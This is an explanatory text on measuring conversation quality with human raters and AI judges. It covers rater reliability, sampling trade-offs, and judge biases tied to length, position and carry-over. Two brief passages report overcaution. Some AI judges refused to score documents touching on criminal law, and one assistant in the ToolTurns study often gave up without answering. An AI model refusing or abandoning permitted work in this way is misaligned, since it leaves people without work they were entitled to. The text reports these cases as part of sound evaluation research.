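Once the question is clear, averaging several raters' scores removes some of the remaining noise. Suppose that a share r of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between conversations, and the rest, 1 − r, is random error. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the real differences unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is usually written as the Spearman–Brown formula:

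R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

To find the number of raters for a desired reliability R, the developer can turn it round:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If a single rater's reliability is 0.26, the Alexa figure for the interaction so far, reaching a reliability of 0.8 requires 0.8 × 0.74 / (0.26 × 0.2) = 11.4 raters, which rounds up to 12. If it is 0.5, roughly the intraclass correlation for coding sessions, four raters are enough. The table gives results for several starting values.

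| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 raters | Average of 5 raters | Raters needed for 0.8 | Raters needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 12 | 26 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

Many studies use three raters, which is plenty when a single rater's reliability is 0.75. At 0.26, the average of three ratings is only about as reliable as one rater in the SWE-chat study. Improving the question can take much less work than adding raters. If clearer instructions raise a single rater's reliability from 0.26 to 0.5, the developer needs four raters instead of 12. For a 50-exchange conversation, that saves about seven hours of reading.

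The r in the formula should measure how reliable the scores are, as an intraclass correlation does. Percentage agreement won't work, and a rank correlation is only a rough substitute, so the figure of 12 is an estimate. The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. If every reader tends to forget exchange 2 by the time they reach exchange 29, then 12 readers will agree closely on a score that is too high for the rehearsal, and their shared mistake would count as reliability in the formula.

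### Why comparing two assistants is easier

Twelve readers per conversation would be too expensive for most projects. A developer who wants to know which of two assistants is better needs only an accurate average score for each, and errors in the scores of individual conversations largely cancel out in the average.

An assistant's average is uncertain for two reasons. Raters make errors, and the conversations in the sample may be easier or harder than usual. More raters per conversation reduce only the first source of uncertainty, while more conversations reduce both. If the variance between conversations is C, the variance of raters' errors is E, and each of N conversations has k ratings, the variance of the average is

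C/N + E/(Nk)

For a fixed total of T = Nk ratings, this equals (kC + E)/T, which is smallest when k is 1.

With the Alexa value again, C is 0.26 and E is 0.74. If the developer can pay for 300 ratings of each assistant, one rating for each of 300 conversations gives a standard error of 0.058, measured in standard deviations of a single rating. Three ratings for each of 100 conversations give 0.071, and 12 ratings for each of 25 conversations give 0.113, nearly twice the first figure. The last design scores each conversation fairly reliably but gives the least precise comparison of the assistants.

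Riley and colleagues tested this trade-off with real ratings of machine translation. Seven professional translators had rated the output of 15 systems for English to German, and six had rated 13 systems for English to Chinese, on the same 181 source documents. Three translators rated each document in each language pair. The researchers repeatedly drew samples from these ratings to simulate smaller studies, and checked how often a second simulated study confirmed the significant differences between systems found in the first. They compared studies with one rating per document to studies with two ratings on half as many documents, and they recommend one rating per document.

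The same data show that agreement grows when each rater's judgments are combined across documents. On a single document, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. The correlation used was Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two rankings put the same pair in the same order. Over all the documents both translators had rated, the correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.85. The Chinese raters agreed less than the German raters on individual documents but more on the overall ranking of systems, so low agreement on individual documents doesn't rule out high agreement on the systems.

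A study with one rater per conversation still needs several raters overall. If one person rated everything, their peculiar tastes would affect every score, and adding conversations would not average them out. Riley and colleagues recommend dividing the work equally between raters and having the same rater judge every system's version of a document. For assistants, this means giving each rater the same number of conversations from each version of the assistant, on matching tasks where possible.

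Averaging over many conversations also explains why *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.969 between two runs of the same evaluation, which seems to contradict the findings above. Crowdworkers talked with chatbots on any subject they liked, sent at least ten messages, and then rated the conversation from 0 to 100 on seven qualities, such as whether it was interesting, consistent or repetitive. The 0.969 measures how closely the average scores of ten chatbots matched across the two runs, not how far two people agree about a conversation. For pairs of workers who had talked with the same set of chatbots, the correlations clustered around 0.6 to 0.7 among workers who had passed a quality check, and were spread almost at random among those who had failed.

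Each chatbot's average came from roughly 108 conversations in the first run and 84 in the second. The Spearman–Brown formula also applies here, with each conversation treated as one measurement of the chatbot's quality. If a single conversation had a reliability of only 0.25, an average over about 95 conversations would have a reliability of 0.969.

Screening workers and adjusting their scores also helped. Each worker unknowingly talked with a deliberately broken chatbot that gave random, garbled replies, and Ji and colleagues discarded workers whose ratings didn't clearly separate it from the other chatbots. This removed 31% of workers in the first run and 44% in the second. The researchers also adjusted each worker's scores for harshness and for how widely they spread their ratings.

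The ten chatbots differed a lot in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Two versions of a current assistant may be much closer in quality. For 82% of chatbot pairs, the two runs agreed on which chatbot, if either, was significantly better at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. That is a good result, but almost one conclusion in five changed despite the near-perfect correlation.

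### When more raters per conversation are worth it

The case for one rater per conversation assumes that the only cost of adding a conversation is the reading, as with existing logs. A developer who pays people to hold new conversations has to pay for those too. If a new conversation costs g and each reading costs c, the best number of raters per conversation is about √((E/C) × (g/c)). With the Alexa values and g equal to c, this gives 1.7, so two raters are slightly better than one. If g is four times c, the best number is three or four.

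The best number of ratings per item also depends on what the ratings are used to measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulated data to compare two models by how closely they matched human judgments. More items with fewer ratings each worked better when the comparison counted wins, but more ratings per item worked better when it used the average size of the models' errors. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise finds that more ratings per item are efficient with measures that are sensitive to the spread of opinion. One rating can't distinguish a conversation that everyone scores 3 from one that half the raters score 1 and the other half 5. Measuring how often clinicians are divided therefore requires several of them to rate the same conversation.

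Several raters are also necessary if a single verdict has consequences, for example when a conversation may have endangered someone.

Even a study that needs only averages should have some overlap between raters, because agreement can't be measured without it. *ConvoDrift* strikes a good compromise between overlap and coverage. All three annotators rated 175 conversations, two rated each of another 300, and one rated each of the remaining 375. The 1,500 ratings covered 850 conversations, compared with 500 if all three annotators had rated everything, and the shared 175 were enough to calculate agreement.

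### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Reliability is how repeatable a measurement is, and validity is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A team can raise reliability without improving validity. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Common Law Annotations* by having six pairs of researchers develop separate instructions for the same task. Each pair rated chatbot replies to short prompts from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and how human they sounded. The pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions, rated 50 replies independently, and met to discuss their disagreements.

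Two of the pairs had to rate the same replies again after each discussion until their average kappa reached 0.7. Both succeeded, but raters agreed less across the two pairs than within them. Each pair had made up its own rules for hard cases. For information content, one pair rewarded specific replies, while the other rewarded long and factually correct ones. The other four pairs moved on to new replies after every discussion and never reached 0.7.

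Lee and colleagues then gave each pair's instructions to crowdworkers. The fourth pair's instructions produced the highest agreement on information content, with a kappa of 0.54 between workers who used them. But kappa was only 0.15 to 0.20 between those workers and workers who used the third, fifth and sixth pairs' instructions. On how human a reply sounded, kappa was 0.56 among the fourth pair's workers and 0.20 to 0.24 between them and the others. The fourth pair's instructions may have been the best, but high agreement among the workers who used them can't show that. Agreement between groups was higher for appropriateness, apparently because people already had a similar idea of what it meant.

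The replies in this study were short, and "a good conversation" leaves far more room for private rules than "an informative reply". A rubric for the interview rehearsal might ask only whether the assistant stayed polite and finished with a usable closing statement. Raters would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would miss all three of the assistant's failures. A developer can guard against this by having a second team write its own rubric without seeing the first, then comparing the two teams' scores on the same conversations. Planting a few known faults in the transcripts tests whether a conversation gets a lower score when the assistant breaks an instruction, which agreement alone cannot show.

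## Setting up an AI judge and comparing it with people

An AI judge is a language model that does a rater's job. The developer gives it a prompt containing a rubric and some or all of a conversation, and it returns a label, often with a short reason. The main attraction is speed. A model can judge every reply in a 50-exchange conversation, with the full history each time, in minutes instead of the 22 hours that fresh human raters would need. But its labels are useful only if they match the ones careful people would give. In the tests described here, agreement ranged from worse than guessing to fairly good, and depended heavily on how much work people had done for the judge beforehand.

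### What the judge receives

A judge can answer yes or no, give a score, or choose between two conversations. Choosing requires putting both conversations in one prompt, and, as with human comparisons, the result doesn't show faults that both conversations share. The developer should run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, in case the judge favours whichever conversation comes first. Scores avoid these problems, but some judges are more lenient than others. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, had three AI judges score the same replies, and one gave scores 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the other two.

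Ye and colleagues also put only one criterion in each prompt, so that a good impression on one criterion wouldn't affect the judge's answer on another. This multiplies the number of prompts, which is much less of a problem with a model judge than with a human one.

The most important choice is how much of the conversation to show the judge at once. One option is a sliding window, which shows the judge a fixed number of exchanges at a time, such as exchanges 1 to 10, then 6 to 15, and so on through the transcript. The table applies the main options to the interview rehearsal.

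| What the judge receives | What this can hide |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, for one verdict | Which exchange lowered the score. All the evidence is there, but the judge has to find it |
| One reply with everything before it | The slow change of role, if each reply is only slightly friendlier than the last |
| One reply with the last few exchanges | The forgotten instruction, the contradiction and the original role |
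| A sliding window of ten exchanges | The same three, although the judge may notice the tone softening |
| One reply and a question written for it | Everything the question doesn't ask about |

A window would have to cover at least 14 exchanges to include both remarks about travel, and at least 28 to include both the rule about the hospital project and the reply that broke it.

Judging a conversation in parts can also cause false alarms. Each dialogue in *ToolTurns* has an opening request and two follow-ups, and the judge sees only the part containing a request when it decides whether the assistant met it. In one case, the assistant looked up a user's digital wallet and correctly reported what it held. The user then asked for a breakdown, a second lookup came back empty, and the assistant repeated the earlier figures. The judge called them fabricated because it hadn't received the part with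 the first lookup. It was wrong about the fabrication, though the answer may still have been wrong because the assistant ignored the conflict between the two lookups.

This could distort a study of long conversations. All nine assistants in ToolTurns scored lower on both follow-ups than on the opening request, with drops of 2 to 16 percentage points by the second. The judge's reasons mentioned unsupported content in 7.3% of failed opening requests and 16.5% of failed follow-ups. Some of the apparent decline may therefore come from evidence missing from the prompt, though ToolTurns doesn't measure how much.

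The judge's instructions can cause errors too. In another dialogue, an assistant correctly converted a September meeting time to 9 a.m. Pacific, although its conversion tool had ignored daylight saving time and returned 8 a.m. The judge had instructions to check answers against the tool's results, so it marked the correct answer wrong.

### The same judges with and without a person's question

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of setting up a judge. Its test has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a request where a good answer depends on something earlier in the conversation. The model may have to follow an instruction from the first message, remember a fact about the user, return to an earlier version of a document, or stand by its own previous advice when the user gets it wrong. In one conversation, a user looking for a restaurant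 mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes.

Six models answered the requests. Experienced raters marked each answer as a pass or a fail, and two layers of reviewers checked the marks.

In the first set-up, the judge received the full conversation, the answer and general criteria for that type of test. Its verdicts matched the raters' 36% of the time. In the second, it received the answer and a yes-or-no question that a person had written for that test, such as whether any recipes contained nuts. Agreement rose to 93%. The paper's table gives slightly higher figures, 37% and 94%. The gap was large for all four types of test, and the researchers reached the same conclusion with either GPT-4o or Claude as the judge.

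The 36% agreement is even worse than it looks, because the raters failed about 77% of the answers and a judge that failed everything would have matched them 77% of the time. To agree only 36% of the time, the judge must have passed at least half of the answers that the raters failed. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suggest that the models judged these tests poorly because they couldn't pass the tests themselves. GPT-4o passed only about 13%, and a model that overlooks the allergy when it writes recipes may well overlook it again when it marks another model's recipes. The 93% agreement is still strong after correction for chance, with a kappa of about 0.8.

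But the second judge had an easier task. The person who wrote the question had already noticed the allergy, connected it with the recipes and decided that this was what mattered, so the judge only had to look for nuts. This approach still requires human work, but at an earlier stage.

Trained workers spent an average of 74 minutes on each test when they started from a conversation drafted by models, and 154 minutes when they started from scratch. These times include editing or writing the conversation as well as the question. At 74 minutes each, 273 tests take about 335 hours. Just reading one of the conversations, which average 1,232 words, would take a rater about five minutes.

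The effort is worthwhile because the questions can be reused. The conversation is fixed and only the last reply changes, so a developer can use the same question to mark every model's answer. But if 100 people each hold a new, real conversation with an assistant, every conversation goes differently, and somebody has to work out what to ask about each one.

A partial solution is to turn each of the user's standing instructions into a question and ask it about every later reply. In the rehearsal, a person who had read only exchange 2 could write "Does this reply mention the hospital project?", and a judge could apply it to exchanges 3 to 40. That would catch the failure in exchange 29 without anyone having to find it first, but it would miss the contradiction about travel, because the user never gave an instruction about travel.

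The 93% also comes from favourable conditions, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left out tests whose questions were too hard for the models of the time to answer. The questions are narrow too. For example, a reply with no recipes would pass a question that only checks whether the reply contains nuts.

The judges in this experiment are now old, and a current model would probably do better than 36% with the raw conversation. But the underlying difficulty remained in 2026. In Ye and colleagues' tests of 12 to 76 turns, the best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in only 41% of its answers. Those tests are strict, averaging about 30 requirements each, but a judge that had to work out the requirements itself would face much the same problem as the models taking the test.

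### Judges against five raters per reply

MultiChallenge deliberately uses conversations that are hard for models. Subasic and colleagues tested judges on more ordinary conversations, the 800 scripted dialogues in the UPHELD dataset. They hid a reply from the script and had a model write a replacement. Five people scored how closely the replacement matched the original in content and in style, and judged whether it was a reasonable way to continue the conversation. The AI judges received the conversation and both replies, and in most prompts the researchers asked them how far the two replies conveyed the same information.

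The judges' scores correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.23 to 0.40 for content and 0.15 to 0.35 for style, depending on the prompt. A much simpler measure did better, at 0.58 for content and 0.41 for style. It converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the reply's meaning, and calculates how similar the two embeddings are.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict people's scores from all the measures together, including the AI judges, the embeddings and counts of shared words. Its predictions had a correlation with people's scores of 0.63 for content and 0.61 for style. The researchers describe the improvement over the best single measure as about 30%, but it was 9% for content and 49% for style.

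Most developers couldn't use this combination as it stands, because several of its measures need a human-written reply to compare with, which real conversations don't include. The best-performing version also transferred poorly to two other collections of dialogues. Its correlation for content fell to 0.23 and 0.32, while a different type of statistical model, which had done slightly worse on UPHELD, reached 0.49 and 0.54. Anyone building such a combination should test it on conversations from a different source before relying on it.

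Whether a reply was reasonable is the closest of the three questions to what a developer usually wants to know, because raters could answer it without looking at the original. None of the AI judges had a correlation above 0.13 with people's answers. Raters found most replies reasonable, which left little variation to predict, so this result is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems, but it gives little reason to think they work.

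Small changes to the prompt affected the results. Giving the judges the instructions written for human raters lowered the correlation for content from 0.40 to 0.36. Asking a yes-or-no judge to explain its answer seems to have lowered it from 0.40 to 0.23, but the published prompt with an explanation asks whether the reply seems natural and human, while the one without asks whether it contains the same information. The drop therefore doesn't establish that explanations make judges worse. A developer should use one set of human-labelled conversations to choose among several prompts and another to measure the chosen prompt's agreement with the human labels, because the best prompt will look better than it is on the set used to choose it.

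The judges did worst where people disagreed. All five raters gave the same score in about a quarter of cases, and in those cases a judge using a 1-to-5 scale matched them 63% of the time. When only two of the five agreed on the most common score, the judge matched it 34% of the time. For a yes-or-no judge, the match rate fell from 93% to 76%.

Some of this is unavoidable, since a judge can't agree with everyone when people disagree with each other. Removing disputed conversations from the check makes the labels cleaner and the judge look better, but the developer then can't tell how the judge will handle the disputed conversations it meets later. It is better to keep them and report the judge's agreement with people separately for clear and disputed cases.

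The judges had only about a hundred words of earlier conversation to read on average, so conversation length can't explain the weak correlations. UPHELD also can't show how the judges would perform on conversations of 40 exchanges.

### Predicting what participants thought

The raters in both of those studies were readers, whereas AttuneBench, the set of conversations about emotional subjects, has judgments from participants. Lubrano and colleagues asked 11 models to predict those judgments. The models went through each conversation one exchange at a time, without seeing what came next, and answered questions about the whole conversation at the end.

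On yes-or-no questions about what the assistant did, the models matched the participants' answers 83 to 86% of the time. They matched 77 to 83% of the time on what participants would have liked the assistant to do. All 11 models showed this gap, which is unsurprising because participants often don't state their wishes in the transcript. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

Predicting which of two replies a participant preferred was harder still. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models ranked three versions of a reply, five of the 11 produced rankings that had a slight negative correlation, on average, with the participants' rankings.

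The best model for one question was often poor at another. Opus 4.7 was best at predicting preferred replies, but last at predicting what participants wanted on the yes-or-no questions and second to last at predicting their ratings of the assistant's emotional skills over the whole conversation. Qwen 2.5 72B was best at predicting those overall ratings and worst at predicting preferred replies. Mistral Large led on the yes-or-no questions, but when rating how well the assistant had suited the conversation on a four-point scale, it was right 24.5% of the time, which is about chance. Only GPT-5.5 was near the top for both preferred replies and the conversation as a whole. A judge's accuracy on single turns is therefore little reason to trust it on whole conversations, and developers should check the two separately.

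Giving the models a participant's psychological profile and mood before the conversation didn't improve most models' overall scores, and neither did having them write out their reasoning. The transcripts may be part of what limits the scores, since in the small trial with seven conversations, the three human annotators did about as well as the models, with the best annotator somewhat ahead.

The models' accuracy about the assistant's behaviour also fell slightly as conversations went on, from 87% in the first third to 83% in the last. The researchers suggest that the topic may have drifted or the situation may have become more ambiguous. The drop occurred over short conversations, with a median of only six exchanges.

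### Better results in 2026

Two studies from the University of California, Santa Cruz, found closer agreement. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) had AI assistants solve programming problems by talking with a simulated user. An AI judge read each whole dialogue and scored it from 1 to 3 for naturalness and for coherence. Naturalness meant how easy the assistant was to understand and talk to. Coherence meant whether its messages followed logically and led towards a solution.

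People also scored 360 of the dialogues the judge scored, 30 for each of 12 combinations of model and software. The judge's agreement with them, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. King and Flanigan attribute the lower agreement on coherence partly to the difficulty of assessing the logical flow of an entire dialogue. Coherence is also the more useful question for finding failures that span several turns, because it requires that assessment.

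The judge was better at ranking systems than at scoring dialogues. When people's ratings clearly separated two systems, the judge agreed with people about which was better in all 42 pairs for naturalness and in 43 of 51 pairs for coherence.

ToolTurns reports similar agreement between its judge and people, with a kappa of 0.68 on whether the assistant had met a request and 0.53 on five aspects of dialogue quality, though it doesn't say how many dialogues people checked. It also shows that good agreement on one question doesn't justify using the judge for another, since quality scores that people have confirmed can still be a poor guide to which assistant is most useful. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score of the nine assistants but the second-lowest success rate. It did few lookups and said little that the results contradicted, which the quality rubric rewarded, but it often gave up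 without answering. Across all nine assistants, the rankings by quality and by success had a correlation of only 0.23.

### What good agreement can hide

A judge can get an average right while getting many conversations wrong. Suppose assistant A fails in 10 of 100 conversations and assistant B in 20 of 100. For each assistant, the judge finds half the failures and mistakenly flags an equal number of sound conversations. It therefore reports the correct totals, 10 for A and 20 for B, but half the conversations it flags are sound and it misses half the real failures. The developer could rely on this judge to compare the two assistants, but not to find the conversations in which someone came to harm.

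The judge's errors won't always cancel out. If it misses more of A's failures than B's, perhaps because A sounds more confident, the comparison is wrong as well. A single agreement figure for both assistants could hide this, so the developer should calculate agreement for each assistant separately.

King and Flanigan's ranking results need to be interpreted with similar care. Their 12 systems form 66 pairs, but the check left out 24 pairs for naturalness and 15 for coherence because people's ratings hadn't clearly separated the two systems. The judge's success with the clearer pairs is weak evidence that it could tell a new version of an assistant from the old one.

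Researchers often use several AI judges to gain confidence in the judgments. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which come from three different companies. Over 77,481 decisions, the judges agreed with a kappa of 0.835, and they ranked the 22 model configurations in almost the same order. They favoured models from their own family by only 0.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

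The agreement is impressive for conversations of up to 76 turns, but the judges had the same kind of help as in MultiChallenge. Each received the full history, a specific criterion and notes on borderline cases. Ye and colleagues fixed the correct answers and criteria before adding from 5 to more than 40 irrelevant turns. This is a sensible way to build a long test because nobody has to search a long transcript for what matters, but it works only when the developer writes the conversation.

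The 0.835 also measures agreement among judges, not agreement with people. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of decisions, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. In the second case the judges agree perfectly. Models that have learned from similar text and receive the same prompt could easily share mistakes, just as human readers may all forget exchange 2.

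## Testing an AI judge for errors that grow with length

A judge that agrees with people about conversations of six exchanges may still fail on conversations of fifty. People often call such failures "length bias", but the phrase runs together five different errors:

- The judge becomes less accurate as it has more to read.
- It misses cross-turn failures, which have more room to occur in a long conversation.
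- It prefers longer replies.
- Its verdict depends on where the evidence sits in the transcript, or on which of two candidates comes first.
- Its earlier verdicts influence later ones when it judges many items in one session.

These errors need different remedies. For example, cutting a transcript into short windows gives the judge less to read but hides most failures that span several turns.

### Accuracy on longer inputs

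Researchers measure input length in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words, so a conversation with 50 exchanges of 250 words each has about 17,000 tokens.

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports a very low limit on the length AI judges can handle. In a pilot, four judges were given a text, a question about it and two answers, and asked which answer was better. There were 150 tests at each of seven lengths. Most of the judges did well at lengths under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, or about 12 exchanges, all four were right less than half the time, which is no better than guessing.

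A few months later, much the same team reported a far higher limit. *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had 13 judges compare two sets of notes that a model had kept while working through a long text or conversation. Most judges stayed above 50% accuracy up to 64,000 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of some judges from both papers. The *LongRM* figures are from the full benchmark, not the pilot.

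| Benchmark | Judge | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongRM* | Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
| *LongRM* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| *LongRM* | Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65% | 55% | 27% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| *MemoryRewardBench* | Llama 3.3 70B | – | 65% | 58% | 58% | 45% | 36% |
| *MemoryRewardBench* | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 72% | 69% | 75% | 75% | 63% |
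| *MemoryRewardBench* | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 71% | 80% | 78% | 73% | 69% |

All three tests included Llama 3.3 70B, which fell below 50% at 4,000 tokens in the pilot, at 16,000 in the full *LongRM* benchmark and at 64,000 in *MemoryRewardBench*. So the length at which an AI judge fails depends on the task as well as the model.

The difficulty of the tests also varied with length. Having 32 times as much to read is very unlikely to have made Gemini 2.5 Pro a better judge, so the longest tests in *LongRM* were probably easier. In *MemoryRewardBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 did best on long pieces of writing, which made up 24% of the tests at 8,000 tokens and 40% at 16,000. That larger share explains part of its apparent improvement.

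A judge that guesses is right half the time, so scores far below 50% have another explanation. A score of 1% means that the judge hardly ever returned a usable answer. Both papers count an answer in the wrong format as an error. Con-J-Qwen2-7B could also take in only 32,000 tokens of text at once (its context window). A developer should count unusable answers separately from wrong ones, because software can detect an unusable answer and try again.

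*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found the same dependence on the task. It tested judges on reports, stories and other documents averaging about 9,000 tokens. For four of the stronger judges, accuracy generally fell with length in three of the six collections but did not fall steadily in the others. Some judges also refused to score documents that touched on criminal law. If a judge refuses conversations about suicide in the same way, the developer will have no verdicts on some of the conversations that matter most.

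Most of this evidence comes from documents. The tests closest to a chat are the dialogue tasks in *MemoryRewardBench*, some of which are hundreds of turns long. Most of the judges did worst on these tasks. Judges did better when the notes labelled each stretch of dialogue with its topic, and removing the labels lowered four judges' scores by 12 to 15 percentage points. A developer could try adding a similar topic index to long transcripts, though it would not necessarily help a judge notice that two remarks about travel conflict.

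### Noticing a failure and reporting it

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined cross-turn failures in 100 test conversations with an assistant that takes orders for a coffee company in Singapore. Each conversation had 5 to 9 user messages. Human reviewers found 23 defects, such as phantom items in the cart and orders that the assistant would not place after the customer had confirmed. The gate, the automatic check that decided whether a conversation had failed, flagged none of them.

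The gate never used the AI judge's scores, so its results don't show whether the judge detected these failures. The gate failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge separately passed or failed each conversation on three qualities (understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalisation) and could add a note about a suspected bug.

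The judge wrote such a note 125 times in a set of 220 conversations. A keyword count found that 114 of the notes described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order. The rubric had no category for either problem, and the judge marked down 113 of these cases for brand voice. The paper doesn't match the notes to the 23 defects, so readers can't tell how many of those defects the judge noticed.

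Some of the notes were probably false alarms. When two people independently checked 80 of the company's test conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. Together they flagged 20% of the conversations, while the judge wrote notes on 57%. If defects were about as common in the larger set, more than half of the notes were wrong. But the two people also missed defects, since most of their disagreements were over a real fault that only one of them had seen.

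Zhang and colleagues argue that judges catch faults within a single reply better than faults that span several turns. Their evidence is thin, because they rate the judge's success on each type of fault in words such as "medium" and "very low", and most of the judge's notes were about the multi-turn faults it supposedly missed. The study covers one company, its test conversations deliberately included many difficult multi-turn cases, and a single analyst identified the 23 defects.

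It does show that a developer has to test the whole system, including what happens to the judge's output. In the interview rehearsal, a judge might write that the assistant had mentioned a confidential project and then, for lack of a better category, deduct a point for tone. Adding a category for broken instructions would let the judge record the error correctly. The developer would also need to connect that category to the alarm, because if the alarm never flags anything, no later correction can recover the failure rate.

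### A preference for long replies

People prefer longer replies too, which makes this bias hard to define. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and three AI judges compare spoken replies in dialogues of up to three exchanges. People chose the longer reply 56.5% of the time and the shorter one 43.5%, a gap of 12.9 percentage points before rounding. Among the AI judges, the gap was 4.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo.

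The paper concludes that AI judges overvalue length more than people do, based on a figure of 17.3 for AI judges and 12.9 for people. But 17.3 is the figure for the worst of the three judges, and its margin of error overlaps with the one for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much weaker preference for length than people did, and agreed with them most overall.

A judge that copied people's choices perfectly would also have a gap of 12.9 points. Some of that gap may be deserved, because a longer reply can contain more useful information. Du and colleagues found that very short replies scored poorly, but that length beyond a certain minimum added little. A developer can measure the bias itself by adding sentences that contain nothing new to a reply and checking whether the judge's score goes up.

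This preference could hide a decline in quality over a long conversation. In the same study, replies tended to get longer from the first exchange to the third while the share of new information in them fell, so a judge that rewards length would score the later replies too high. Three exchanges are too few to show whether these trends continue in longer conversations.

Chen's team describes a case in which length badly misled an AI judge. Someone asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but devoted only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation, which was the whole difficulty. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

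### The order of the candidates and the place of the evidence

A judge that compares two texts should prefer the same one when the developer swaps their order. Chen and colleagues tested this with 263 pairs of creative writing and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times, and so preferred a different text each time. A judge that chose at random would do this for half of the pairs.

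The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives each judge's accuracy on only the pairs where it preferred the same text in both orders.

| Judge | Pairs where it contradicted itself | Accuracy over both orders | Accuracy on the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 11% | 56% | 57% |
| GLM-5.1 | 18% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43% | 59% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 53% | 55% |
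| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 51% | 55% |

When the order of a pair was reversed, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave contradictory verdicts more often than random guessing would, so position must have strongly influenced their choices. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Kimi-K2.6 hardly ever changed its verdict but was right only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a stable verdict on just 100 pairs and was correct on 72 of them. Running both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts can therefore make a judge more accurate, but it leaves many pairs without a verdict. The pairs with stable verdicts are probably easier, so a developer shouldn't expect the same accuracy on the others.

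Judges also became less consistent with longer inputs. When Tang and colleagues swapped the order of the two sets of notes in *MemoryRewardBench*, only two of the judges they tested this way stayed reasonably consistent beyond 32,000 tokens. The order affected judgments most when both sets of notes had led to a correct answer and the judge had to compare them on quality alone. Developers comparing two good assistants face a similar problem, since the differences are slight.

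The direction of the bias also varies between judges. On the dialogue tasks, Llama 3.3 70B was right 59% of the time when the better notes came first and 28% when they came second. GLM-4.5-Air had the opposite bias, at 52% and 63%. A fixed correction in favour of the second candidate would therefore reduce the bias in Llama 3.3 70B but increase it in GLM-4.5-Air.

To find out whether the judge overlooks evidence in certain parts of a transcript, the developer has to move the evidence and leave everything else as it was, because swapping candidates doesn't reveal this. In the rehearsal, the rule about the hospital project is in exchange 2, where the judge may find it more easily than in the middle of the conversation. The developer could move it to exchange 15, for example.

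### Verdicts that carry over

If a developer has a judge score many replies in one session, the judge's earlier verdicts stay in the text it reads and can influence the next one. Mathur and colleagues found a similar weakness in human raters. The influence could lead a judge to repeat its earlier verdicts or to react against a run of identical ones.

The risk is greatest when the judge works through a single long conversation. By the time it reaches the reply that mentions the hospital project, it may have passed 28 replies in a row. The developer can prevent this by having the judge assess each reply in a new session that contains the full conversation up to that point but none of the judge's earlier verdicts. For 50 exchanges, the judge then reads about 425,000 tokens in total instead of 17,000.

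The benchmarks described above don't measure carry-over, but a developer can check for it with a simple test. The judge scores the same reply alone, after 20 replies that clearly pass, and after 20 that clearly fail. If the score changes, the developer should score each item in a separate session, or at least shuffle the order of unrelated items.

### Would a judge share the assistant's weakness?

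Developers train both assistants and judges on preference data, which consists mostly of short conversations. An assistant and a judge might therefore lose track of an early instruction at about the same point in a long conversation, and the judge would then approve replies that break that instruction. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suspected something similar when models that failed their tests also graded other models' answers poorly.

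The best evidence comes from *LongRM*, in which Tang and colleagues took judges that had been trained to judge only short texts and retrained them on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. To get reliable verdicts for such long texts, they picked out the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the answers from those alone. Then they put the irrelevant passages back and trained the judges to reach the same verdicts from the full texts. In a second stage, they trained the judges to give explanations that matched their verdicts.

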